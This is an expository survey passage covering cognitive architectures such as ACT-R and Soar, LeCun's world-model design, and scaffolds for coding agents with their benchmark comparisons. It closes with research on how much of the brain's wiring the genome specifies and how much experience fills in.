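The main evidence for these architectures is how closely they reproduce human behaviour. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people pressed a key to show where something appeared on a screen, and named the pitch of a tone aloud. After practice, they took 279 milliseconds for the first task and 445 for the second when doing each alone, and 283 and 456 when doing both at once. ACT-R reproduces this near-perfect overlap even though it can fire only one rule at a time, because a tone takes longer to detect, so the two tasks need the rule system at different moments.

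This is a success for ACT-R but weak evidence for its bottleneck, because a rival architecture, EPIC, lets many rules fire at once and also predicts that people can overlap these tasks. An experiment in which both tasks needed a rule at the same moment would be a better test.

Modellers can also check whether a model makes the same mistakes as people, and about as often. For example, a model that accepts partial matches will sometimes retrieve "3 + 5 = 8" when adding 3 and 4, if that fact is much more active than "3 + 4 = 7". Spaun takes longer to count further, and its times also vary more, as people's do.

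To compare a model with brain images, researchers assign each buffer to a brain region. Anderson and colleagues place retrieval in one part of the prefrontal cortex, goals in another, and rule selection in the basal ganglia. They can then run a model, record when each module is busy, and predict how the blood-oxygen signal in its region will rise and fall. Modellers usually adjust the size of the predicted signal for each region to fit the data, so the informative test is whether the predicted signal changes between easy and hard problems in the same way as the measured one.

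Adjustable numbers, or *free parameters*, can make any of these fits look better than it is. With F set to 0.3 seconds and no noise or context, the chunk in the earlier example takes 0.5 seconds to retrieve at first and 1.75 seconds after the 96-second wait. A modeller can match either time alone by changing F, but this doesn't alter their ratio of 3.5, so measuring that ratio would support the theory. The test is much weaker if the modeller can also change the decay rate, d, because lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the ratio to about 1.75.

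Modellers can reduce this problem by keeping the same values in every model, and many ACT-R models keep d at 0.5. But *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) points out that published descriptions of the theory treat decay differently without explaining why. Modellers have even more freedom with the production rules than with the numbers, because they write new rules for each task. Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued in 2000 that a good fit means little unless we also know which results the theory could not have fitted. The most convincing results are therefore predictions that modellers made before they saw the data.

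### Narrow competence and the defenders' reply

Anderson's and Newell's groups wanted a single theory of the whole mind, but the working models are mostly narrow. ACT-R models have driven simulated cars, piloted aircraft and monitored networks for attacks, and each needed its own hand-written knowledge. Standard ACT-R also needs other software to describe what is on the screen. Its visual module models how long people take to find and identify an object, but does not interpret images itself.

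Defenders reply that the models were meant to explain human thought, including its delays and mistakes, and that a program that adds perfectly would be a poor model of a child learning to add. This is a fair defence of ACT-R, but it works less well for Soar, because Laird says Soar's primary goal is to build general AI agents with complex abilities. Soar has controlled robots and simulated pilots, but it never came close to the broad competence of current language models. The fixed cycle may not have been the main obstacle, since people still had to supply most of the knowledge.

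### Language models as a source of knowledge

Language models can supply those contents. In 2023, James Kirk, John Laird and colleagues connected Soar to GPT-3 so that a simulated robot could learn household tasks, such as tidying a kitchen. Soar's fixed architecture filtered the language model's suggestions. The Soar agent requested several possible goals for each object, checked whether it could understand and carry out each one, and asked for repairs to those it could not. It completed 77 to 94% of the tasks after one attempt at learning them, and all of them when a person could approve or reject its choices.

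Oltramari, in *A Path Towards High-Level Reasoning Through Cognitive Neuro-Symbolic Systems*, proposes to attach neural networks to ACT-R's perception and to attach a store of facts and logical rules to its memory. He prefers ACT-R to a language model as the central component because people can inspect how ACT-R works. He also argues that language models lack basic reasoning abilities, but his examples come from GPT-3 and early ChatGPT, which newer models have surpassed. His argument about inspection is stronger, though being able to read a rule is of limited help if the rule acts on a network's wrong output.

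Cognitive architectures can also help train language models. In 2024, Oltramari and others used the internal decision process of an ACT-R model to fine-tune a language model, which improved the language model's predictions of decisions in a manufacturing task. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) examines language models as translators for the two architectures. A good translator would be useful because Laird considers automatic conversion of programs between ACT-R and Soar impossible. For example, Soar's working memory is unlimited, while ACT-R has to store intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieve them again.

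### LeCun's blueprint

In a 2022 position paper, Yann LeCun proposed a cognitive architecture with six specified modules, in which neural networks would learn almost all of the modules' contents. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how actions would change it. A cost module scores the predicted states, partly with built-in drives whose role Oltramari compares to that of the amygdala in pain and pleasure. An actor searches for actions with a low predicted cost, a short-term memory stores states, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

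The designer fixes the modules and their connections, as in ACT-R, but the modules exchange vectors instead of symbols, so errors can pass back through several modules in training. The world model learns by predicting missing information, such as hidden parts of a video. It predicts a learned summary of the missing part instead of each pixel, so it does not have to guess unpredictable details such as the exact movement of leaves.

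LeCun's group at Meta mainly built the perception and world-model parts. V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video, and a version for robots then trained on about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. To move an object, the system receives a picture of the goal, simulates many sequences of actions in its world model, carries out the first step of the one it predicts will end closest to the goal, and plans again. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in laboratories it had not trained in, with success rates of 65 to 80%.

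V-JEPA 2 has no configurator, and its cost function measures only the distance to the goal picture, with no built-in drives. For longer tasks, people had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps. LeCun's paper left open how a configurator could learn to divide a task into such steps. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to continue the work on world models.

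## Language models inside hand-written programs

The household robot that combined Soar with GPT-3 had a whole cognitive architecture around its language model. Most current systems use a much simpler, ordinary program that calls the model, carries out the actions specified in its output and calls it again. Engineers call this program a *scaffold* or *harness*. This is the most widely used kind of hybrid in 2026, especially for writing software. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 code changes that five coding agents proposed to open projects within six months.

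### One loop of a coding agent

A language model only turns text into more text, so it can't open a file or run a test by itself. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails a test. The agent repeats these steps:

1. Assemble the input (fixed). The scaffold joins its standing instructions, a description of the available tools, the programmer's request and the record of everything done so far.
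2. Call the model (learned). The model writes some reasoning and a request for a tool, for example to run the failing test.
3. Run the tool (fixed). The scaffold executes the command and captures the output.
4. Check the result (partly fixed). After an edit, some scaffolds automatically look for syntax errors and add them to the output. Whether to run the full tests again is usually up to the model.
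5. Repeat or stop (shared). The loop ends when the model gives a final answer instead of requesting a tool, or when the agent reaches the scaffold's limit on steps or time.

On the next pass, the model receives the error message and may output a request to read the file that caused it. A few passes later, it edits the file and reruns the test.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) puts the loop into three formulas. While T(s) = 0, the system computes

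c = C(s),  a ~ π(a|c),  (o, s′) ~ U(s, a).

Here s is the current state, which includes the history, the files and the remaining budget. C builds the model's input c. The only learned component is π, the model's probability distribution over responses, and a is the model's response. U executes a and returns an observation o and a new state s′, and T determines when to stop.

The fixed procedures can call the model. In the scaffold that Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, one procedure keeps the history within the *context window*, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. The designers fixed two thresholds for this procedure. When the history fills 60% of the usable window, the scaffold replaces long, old tool outputs with short placeholders. At 85%, it has the model write a summary of the oldest part.

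Scaffolds differ greatly in how much they prescribe. mini-SWE-agent has roughly 100 lines of Python and gives the model one tool, a command line. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes stricter designs. RepairAgent allows different tools at different stages. Agentless sets the whole sequence in advance: locating the fault, repairing it and validating the repair. This makes it a pipeline much like the older speech recognisers.

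The model and the scaffold exchange text, and no error derivatives pass through the scaffold. Developers can still train a model on records of its work inside a scaffold, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that some models are reportedly optimised for a particular one. This can make the model dependent on that scaffold. In one experiment, models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 percentage points when they moved to another.

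### A catalogue of couplings

In most coding agents the model chooses the next step. Designers can also leave that choice to explicit rules, or give the model only one narrow job. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, catalogue thirteen ways to couple a language model with a program of rules. They sort them by what passes between the two, which one controls the other, how the model takes part in the reasoning, and how the system keeps knowledge over time. These five differ most:

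| Pattern | Job of the model | Job of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Model as Sensor | Read a text and propose facts | Accept or reject each fact |
| Model as Translator | Turn a question into a formal request, and the result into prose | Work out the answer |
| Model Selects, Rules Write | Choose from numbered passages | Show the chosen passages word for word |
| Rules Steer the Model | Phrase questions and judge replies | Decide what to ask next |
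| Division by Competence | Assess the cases that the rules leave open | Decide the cases they cover |

In the sensor pattern, the model might read a contract and identify Acme as the customer, with a supporting quotation. A program checks that the quotation occurs in the contract, and a rule then accepts the fact. Handschuh and colleagues tested the pattern on 376 documents from 100 agreements. Some questions required complete lists, and a model alone, on a low-effort setting, got none of six lists exactly right. When the model extracted facts and rules compiled the lists, the system answered all ten test questions correctly. Extraction had a one-time cost of 43.6 cents, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question, so the hybrid is cheaper only if people ask several dozen questions about the same documents.

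Hand-written rules that steer a language model are well suited to long procedures. In simulated intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions, a hybrid of this kind reached the right decision in all 770 runs. A model that had to apply the same rules by itself was right in 39 of 60 runs with 64 questions and in 31 of 60 runs with 96 questions.

The model alone sometimes did as well as the hybrid or better. In a simulation of telephone triage, the model was right 274 times out of 280 and the hybrid 243 times. Handschuh and colleagues traced the hybrid's errors to a single cause in the part that judged callers' answers, and after the correction the hybrid was right 278 times. On an easy case with five documents, the model alone made no errors in 12 runs and cost less than half as much. They took most of the patterns from applications of their own rule engine, and some have no measurements beyond a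 demonstration. Their results suggest that rules are most useful when a task has many exact steps and skipping one makes the answer wrong.

### Programs and formulas that the model writes

A language model can also write the program itself, producing a new one for each question. ViperGPT, which Dídac Surís and colleagues presented in 2023, answers questions about images this way. Its designers gave a language model a list of Python functions, including one that finds all objects of a named kind in a picture. To work out how many muffins each child in a photograph can have if they share fairly, the model writes a short program that finds the muffins and the children, counts both and divides. An ordinary Python interpreter runs the program, and pre-trained vision networks find the objects.

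Neural module networks also built a separate program for each question, but they learned their modules from the answers. ViperGPT doesn't need this training because its components already exist. Its errors are also easy to trace. For example, if the detector misses a child, the count is visibly wrong even though the division is correct.

Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM, all from 2023, apply the Translator pattern to reasoning problems. Given "All cats are animals. Felix is a cat. Is Felix an animal?", the language model writes the two statements and the question as formulas, and an exact solver determines whether the conclusion follows. If the solver rejects a formula, Logic-LM returns the error message to the model so it can try again. The solver catches badly formed formulas but, like the proof checker Lean, can't check whether a well-formed formula has the intended meaning.

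### Routing questions to exact solvers

A system can answer some questions without calling the language model. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, September 2026) describes a router that does this on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. It sends arithmetic to a calculator, equations to an algebra program and logic questions to an engine that applies the given rules until nothing new follows. Only word problems go to the language model, Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

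The router first replaces the words of a question with symbols of 12 types, so "Calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. A *finite automaton* for each category then reads the sequence, changing state with each symbol, and accepts the question if it ends in an accepting state. A learning algorithm built each automaton by generating sequences and checking whether they belonged to the category, and then tested the automata on 40 labelled questions. The language model made this check for real questions, and a hand-written classifier made it for artificial sequences. Once the automata are built, routing takes less than 0.05 milliseconds.

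The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The token limits apply to the model's answers to word problems.

| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned router, 512 tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 98.3 |
| Learned router, 30 tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 78.0 |
| Program-of-Thought | 96 | 88 | 16 | 88 | 72.0 |
| Tool-calling agent | 95 | 76 | 59 | 5 | 58.7 |

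Program-of-Thought, the best of the agents, has the model write a Python program for every question. Logic questions account for 21 points of the 26-point gap between it and the router. The comparison on those questions is uneven because the model had to write its own reasoning code, while the router could use a finished engine. The tool-calling agent is a better comparison for the routing itself because it had the same solvers as the router. It often failed to call the logic engine and wrote malformed calls to the algebra program. It scored about 19 points below the 30-token router.

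The test had only 100 prompts, 25 per category, and each category came from its own dataset or part of one, so the categories were easy to tell apart. A router with hand-written rules scored 99.0%, so learning brought no gain in accuracy here. The learned router was much faster and used less energy than Program-of-Thought only when the limit was 30 tokens. With a 512-token limit, it used about 50% more energy per question. The result is good evidence that a small model should not do arithmetic or logic when an exact solver is available, but larger models are less likely to make the formatting mistakes that hurt the agents' results.

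### Minimal and elaborate scaffolds on the same model

Developers put much of their engineering into scaffolds and often credit them with higher scores. Researchers can test this by changing the scaffold while keeping the model the same. Many such comparisons run each combination only once, although a model's answers vary from run to run. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore also repeated runs without changing anything.

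They compared mini-SWE-agent with two more elaborate scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. Both add long instructions, automatic shortening of the history, and tools for reading, searching and editing files. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source projects in which tests determine whether a repair works. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in the first run, for the models that attempted the larger task set.

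| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5 | 69.7 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 78.2 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7 | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 |

The average scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across these models differed by only 0.2 points. On a separate set of the 45 hardest tasks, which seven models attempted, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the same model and scaffold. Swapping the model changed the outcome of 26% of tasks.

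The large gap for Qwen3.8-27B probably arises because Claude Code prompts the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit, while OpenCode does not. Reaching the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, 33 of which failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode's solve rate on the hardest tasks was 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent's. A scaffold detail can therefore matter a great deal for one model and hardly at all for another.

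*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 harder tasks. The best and worst scaffolds were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three models. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, the choice of model 2.7% and the task 32%. Most of the rest was variation between runs.

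Smaller comparisons gave similar results. In *CodeClash* (2025), mini-SWE-agent and the fuller SWE-agent ranked the same in four of six pairings of model and contest. The evaluation group METR found in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) that neither product was significantly better than METR's default scaffolds. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of the scaffold Qwen Code on 50 tasks with the same model. The later releases did not solve significantly more of the tasks, but they used nearly twice as many tokens.

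Scaffolds differ most in how many tokens they use. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to about 40, while success rates differed by 0 to 8 points. One reason is that every call resends the standing instructions and the history. The instructions and tool descriptions alone take 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. A light scaffold doesn't always use fewer tokens, though. Liu and Han found that one model took more steps in mini-SWE-agent and used the most tokens there.

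The differences in accuracy are not always small. Liu and Han cite a study in which the scores of five scaffolds with the same model differed by up to 27.4 points, though they note that part of such a gap reflects how well each scaffold was connected to the benchmark. A scaffold can also lower a model's score. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model had to write single methods for an existing program. It scored 66.57 without a scaffold and 39.62 in a ten-step loop in which it had to find the relevant files itself. With 75 steps, it scored 63.51.

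### Whether better models need less scaffolding

Fan and colleagues give the most direct evidence, because they switched individual parts of one scaffold on and off for three sizes of Nemotron-3 model. The table shows how many percentage points each part added to the score on SWE-bench Verified.

| Part of the scaffold | 30 billion parameters | 120 billion | 550 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made file and search tools | +15.0 | +1.6 | −3.6 |
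| A written plan that the model keeps up to date | +11.6 | −2.6 | −2.0 |
| Managing the history, 128,000-token window | +0.4 | +3.8 | +6.0 |
| Managing the history, 32,000-token window | +11.8 | +30.8 | +49.2 |

The ready-made tools helped the smallest model because, when given only a command line, it kept requesting tools that were not available. The largest model could combine several operations in one command, and it did better and cost about half as much to run without the extra tools. Planning kept the smallest model working long enough to attempt a repair. For the largest model, planning mainly reduced repeated checking, which cut the cost by about 30%.

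Managing the history shows the opposite trend. It helped the largest model most, because many of that model's attempts would otherwise have outgrown the context window, and it helped much less when the window was larger. A more capable model can make up for a missing search tool, but it can't continue once its window is full.

Whether the ready-made tools help depends on more than model size. Mistral-Medium-3.5, with 128 billion parameters, gained 23.2 points with them on SWE-bench Verified but lost 6.7 points on command-line tasks. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the type of task, since the model already tended to use the command line for the latter.

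The benefit also seems to have shrunk across generations of models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports success rates of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the scaffold. With the later Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent reached 76.8% and the much more elaborate OpenHands reached 77.6%. But the older range covers more scaffolds, and scores can differ less as they approach 100%. On Dan and colleagues' benchmark, the best combination of model and scaffold solves 99.4% of the tasks.

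An older result suggests that scaffolds have a larger effect. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds that all used GPT-4o on 300 tasks. The best scaffold solved 147 tasks, while 184 were solved by at least one scaffold and only 52 by all five. *ReCreate* concludes that better scaffolds could fix many of the model's failures. But some of the gain from 147 to 184 is probably luck, because five runs of a single scaffold would also solve more tasks together than any one run.

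### Scaffolds that AI designs

If the best scaffold depends on the model, developers have a reason to let a program search for it. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) traces a progression from scaffolds that people design to ones that AI designs. In ADAS, from 2024, one agent writes the code of new agents, and a search keeps designs that score well. SICA went further by having a coding agent edit its own code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a related method, the Self-Taught Optimizer, in which a program repeatedly prompts a language model for better versions of the program and keeps the highest-scoring one.

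Automatically designed scaffolds have so far not clearly outperformed simple hand-written ones. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that an automatically evolved scaffold, which started with only a command line, reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. mini-SWE-agent, a simple hand-written scaffold, has reached about 74%. These figures come from separate studies, so they don't show which method is better.

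Credit assignment is difficult in this kind of search. Backpropagation gives each weight its own derivative, but a scaffold usually gets only a pass or a fail after a long series of steps, and a failure may be unrelated to the last change to its code. *Mendel Gödel Machine* tries to separate repeated failures from accidents by comparing the same agent's behavior on several tasks. Noise between runs makes even the overall score unreliable. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. A search that tries many versions on a small set of tasks will easily select one that scored well by chance.

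Some of the structure stays fixed even when an agent can rewrite its whole scaffold. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the agent can change its instructions, its tools and the code that manages its history. The model's weights stay frozen, and a fixed interface calls the model, executes commands and records each run. *SIA* (2026) also changes the weights once the scaffold stops improving. It also describes Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making improvements can also be revised.

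People still choose the tasks and the measure of success in these systems, and their mistakes affect what the search finds. When Dan and colleagues revised SWE-Bench Pro, they repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. Some tests had rejected correct solutions or accepted incomplete ones. A search that relied on the old scores could have favoured scaffolds that exploited those faults.

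## What the genome fixes in the brain and what experience fills in

The brain's design comes from evolution rather than an engineer, and it has to fit in the genome. Comparing the size of the genome with the size of the brain's wiring gives a first idea of what that design can contain.

### Too many connections to list

A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ connections. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calculates that specifying the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so a complete list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, which hold two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits. Even if the genome described only the brain, it would be about 600,000 times too small to hold that list. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate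 ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate a similar gap for the cortex alone, with about 10⁹ bits in the genome and at least 10¹⁵ in the connections.

A genome can hold enough information to specify the wiring of a very small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which neuron connects to which needs only 302² ≈ 91,000 bits, and its genome holds about 2 × 10⁸ bits. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

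The human genome must instead contain rules that generate connections. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Other rules connect cells by matching molecules on their surfaces, or repeat one small circuit many times. The calculation limits only the length of the rules. It doesn't show how much a newborn brain can do, because short rules can produce elaborate circuits.

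### Zador's case for innate behaviour

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from such rules and not from learning. In one of his arguments, he compares a child with a system that learned to answer questions about images from more than 10 million labelled examples. To get as many, the child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year. The comparison is somewhat weaker now that networks such as DINOv3 learn from images without labels, since children might do the same.

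His stronger evidence comes from animals that have hardly any time to learn. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother from the other species still digs like its biological parents.

Natural selection should favour innate abilities. If one species has 98% of its adult competence at birth and another has 50%, the first will win, other things being equal. Learning is useful when the relevant facts change too quickly for evolution to track. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows. Rats seem to combine innate structure and learning in their sense of place. When pups first explore outside the nest, they already form "place cells", each active in one location, but the locations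 depend on the environment and change when the rat enters a new one.

Zador therefore compares training an artificial network to evolution and lifetime learning combined. Evolution is an outer loop that adjusts the wiring rules over generations, and learning is an inner loop that adjusts connections within one life. He suspects that the small genome is an advantage because it forces evolution to keep general rules. A small genome doesn't seem to be physically necessary, since the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than the human one.

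### A large network from a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, tested whether a short description can produce a network that works without training. Their large network recognises handwritten digits and has 636,010 parameters. A much smaller network plays the part of the genome (strictly, there is one for each layer). The method works as follows:

1. Every unit in the large network gets a label of ten binary digits. A pixel's label encodes its row and column, and a hidden unit's label is simply its number.
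2. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces all the weights of the large network.
3. The large network starts from random weights and trains briefly on 10,000 images.
4. The small network trains to reproduce the resulting weights as well as its few parameters allow.
5. The small network generates a complete new set of weights, and the large network starts its next round of training from these.

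The researchers repeated the last three steps 500 times. They then generated the weights once more and tested the large network without further training. It recognised 94% of new digits, although the small networks had only 1,973 parameters, a 322-fold compression. With 1,038-fold compression, it recognised 79%. When they shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance level, 10%, so the network depended on the particular pattern of weights and not just on their typical size.

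An accuracy of 94% means three times as many errors as the 98% of a fully trained network, though Shuvaev and colleagues describe the two as almost equal. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With 92-fold compression, an untrained convolutional network scored 76%, compared with 89% after full training. The small networks also didn't have to encode the convolutional layout, because the designers supplied it.

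The compressed networks had a head start but did not learn any faster afterwards. From a given level of accuracy, they improved at the same rate as networks that had started from random weights. The results were mixed when the researchers used the generated weights as the starting point for a different task:

| First task | New task | Part transferred | Learning on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
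| Digits | Clothing | Whole network | Slightly slower than from random weights |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Whole network | 1 pass through the data instead of about 20, the same as with uncompressed weights |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | First layer | 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 with uncompressed weights |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Last two layers | Slower than from random weights |

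The early layers seem to contain features useful for many images, and compression seems to extract them well. The last layers are specific to the original task. In another test, a simulated cheetah had to run as fast as possible. Without compression, it often learned to tumble or slide on its back. Compressed versions learned to run normally and adapted faster when gravity increased by half. This supports Zador's suspicion about the benefits of a small genome, but the compression was only 4.9-fold.

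The experiment shows that a short description can encode a specific skill, but it is a poor model of how evolution finds one. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that backpropagation trained both networks and that each round wrote learned weights back into the "genome", which biological inheritance doesn't do. Their method also achieved far less compression than the human brain would need. It could compress larger networks more, since the length of a label grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, but nobody knows whether rules that short could specify a useful cortex.

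Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, used rules that are closer to biology. They calculate the weight between neurons i and j as

wᵢⱼ = Σₐ Σ_b xᵢₐ Oₐ_b xⱼ_b,

where xᵢₐ is how strongly neuron i expresses gene a, and Oₐ_b is how strongly the products of genes a and b promote a connection. Training changes only these quantities, never a single weight directly. In one version, each gene's activity fades with distance from a centre, as it does in developing tissue. This version recognised over 80% of digits with about one four-thousandth of the original parameters. However, an encoding that combined random patterns did about as well with the same number of parameters. Much of the compression in both studies may therefore be possible because digits are easy to recognise.

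### Three accounts of the division

These experiments don't settle which abilities the genome encodes. On one view, it encodes many specialised circuits. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby describe the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs" for problems such as recognising faces, choosing mates and watching for predators. Learning would then mostly fill in details, such as which face belongs to whom. Gary Marcus makes a related argument for building more structure into machines.

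Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) takes nearly the opposite view. Cannell argues that the genome supplies a general learning algorithm, a reward system, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits, and that all significant mental abilities are learned. His reasoning is that evolution can find short programs much more easily than long ones, and that a large area of cortex can have a short description if it consists of copies of one circuit.

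In a third view, the genome controls what the brain learns. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, propose that the brain minimises many cost functions, which vary between areas and change as a child develops. They doubt that a generic algorithm, however powerful, would learn what a person needs, and in the right order.

Byrnes (2026), in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, claims that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, together more than 90% of the human brain by volume, form a *learning subsystem* whose output is initially no more useful to the animal than random output. In this account, the hypothalamus and brainstem form most of a *steering subsystem*, which works from birth and sends rewards and error signals to the rest of the brain. The genome still sets the learning subsystem's learning rules, its large-scale wiring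 and how fast each part learns.

The three views explain an interest in faces differently:

| View | What the genome supplies | What experience adds |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised circuits | A circuit for recognising faces | The faces of particular people |
| General learner | A learning algorithm and rewards | The ability to recognise faces at all |
| Learning and steering | A crude detector that draws attention to faces, plus social rewards | An accurate face recogniser in the cortex |

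Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as one unit when he contrasts learning with innateness. A colt's first steps and a mouse's burrow are strong evidence against the idea that animals learn everything, but these behaviours may come from the brainstem and hypothalamus. In mice, for example, one brainstem circuit detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run. Animals could have such innate behaviours even if the cortex starts out untrained.

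### How an inborn reaction can attach to a learned idea

If the cortex learns its concepts, the genome cannot specify which neurons will represent a dentist or a respected colleague. Yet a person can react to either with fear or shame, and these emotions presumably depend on inborn circuits.

Part of the answer may be that simple detectors guide learning. Marblestone and colleagues describe a 2012 computer model by Shimon Ullman and others that learned to recognise hands without labels. It started with a fixed detector for events in which one thing makes another move. Hands often cause such events, so the model used the detector to find likely images of hands, and learned from them what hands look like and where they are on the body. It then learned to estimate where people are looking, based on a built-in assumption that faces tend to turn towards hands. The resulting system was better than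 the original detector because it could use several kinds of evidence to correct errors in each. The model shows that this method can work, but not that infants use it.

Byrnes has a proposal for how inborn reactions can then respond to the learned concepts. Marblestone explains it in an essay for Asterisk. Special circuits, probably mostly in the striatum, learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Byrnes calls them "Thought Assessors". In the case of a dentist's drill, the process might go like this:

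1. The drill hurts, and the brainstem makes the patient tense up.
2. A predictor for tensing up receives signals from many neurons in the cortex, including some that represent the sound of the drill.
3. Connections from neurons that were active just before the reaction grow stronger, and connections that don't help the prediction weaken.
4. At the next visit, the sound alone activates the predictor. The brainstem uses its output and tenses the muscles before anything hurts.

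A simple rule for the third step is Δwᵢ = α(s − p)cᵢ, where cᵢ is the activity of cortical neuron i, p is the prediction, and s is 1 if the reaction occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If α = 0.5 and only the neuron for the drill is active, that neuron's weight rises from 0 to 0.5 after one painful visit and to 0.75 after two. The genome only has to specify which reaction each predictor should predict. A single layer of connections is enough, so the error doesn't have to travel back through many layers of neurons.

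There may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors. One might predict laughter, which probably evolved as a signal that a play fight is harmless. A baby laughs at being tickled, which is a mild threat in a safe situation. As the child grows up, the predictor could learn to respond to more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, such as jokes.

Marblestone finds the theory promising but says its details are far from validated. Songbirds provide some support. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons respond to whether its own notes move closer to or further from that song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. At least some rewards therefore depend on learned memories and on the social situation, as the theory requires.

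### Cell types and the uniform cortex

Detailed maps of the mouse brain, which several groups published in 2023, seem to fit a division of the brain into learning and steering systems. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the cortex and cerebellum contain the most neurons, but the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of cell types. They infer that a learning system grows by copying the same parts, while a steering system needs new parts for each job. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to act in sequence and in coordination with breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway.

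The maps are good evidence that much genetic detail goes into the deeper regions, but weaker evidence about what the cortex can do at birth, because two circuits can use the same cell types and still differ in their connections. Chen and Macosko took the idea of the two subsystems from Byrnes, so their interpretation does not independently support it.

The cortex has a similar structure throughout. Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2026), in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*, review evidence that the same main cell types and connection patterns recur across cortical areas and mammalian species. Byrnes argues that learning best explains how such similar tissue can handle vision, language and movement. One learning algorithm can produce very different skills from different inputs, as transformers do with text and images.

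Defenders of specialised circuits can reply that the similarity is only approximate. Granier and colleagues note that gene activity in excitatory neurons varies greatly between areas, and Marblestone and colleagues suggest that small changes to a common circuit could make areas compute in different ways. Byrnes treats most of these differences as settings of a single algorithm. The two sides disagree partly about how much two areas must differ before they can be said to run different algorithms, and counting cell types can't settle that question.

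### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

Changing an area's input is a more direct test. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes an operation that researchers developed in newborn hamsters and ferrets. They destroyed the upper layers of a visual centre in the midbrain and cut the nerve fibres that normally carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, which relays them to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, so the auditory cortex received visual signals.

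Neurons in the ferrets' auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. In a later experiment, the ferrets could tell lights from sounds even after researchers had destroyed the normal visual relay. They lost this ability when the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

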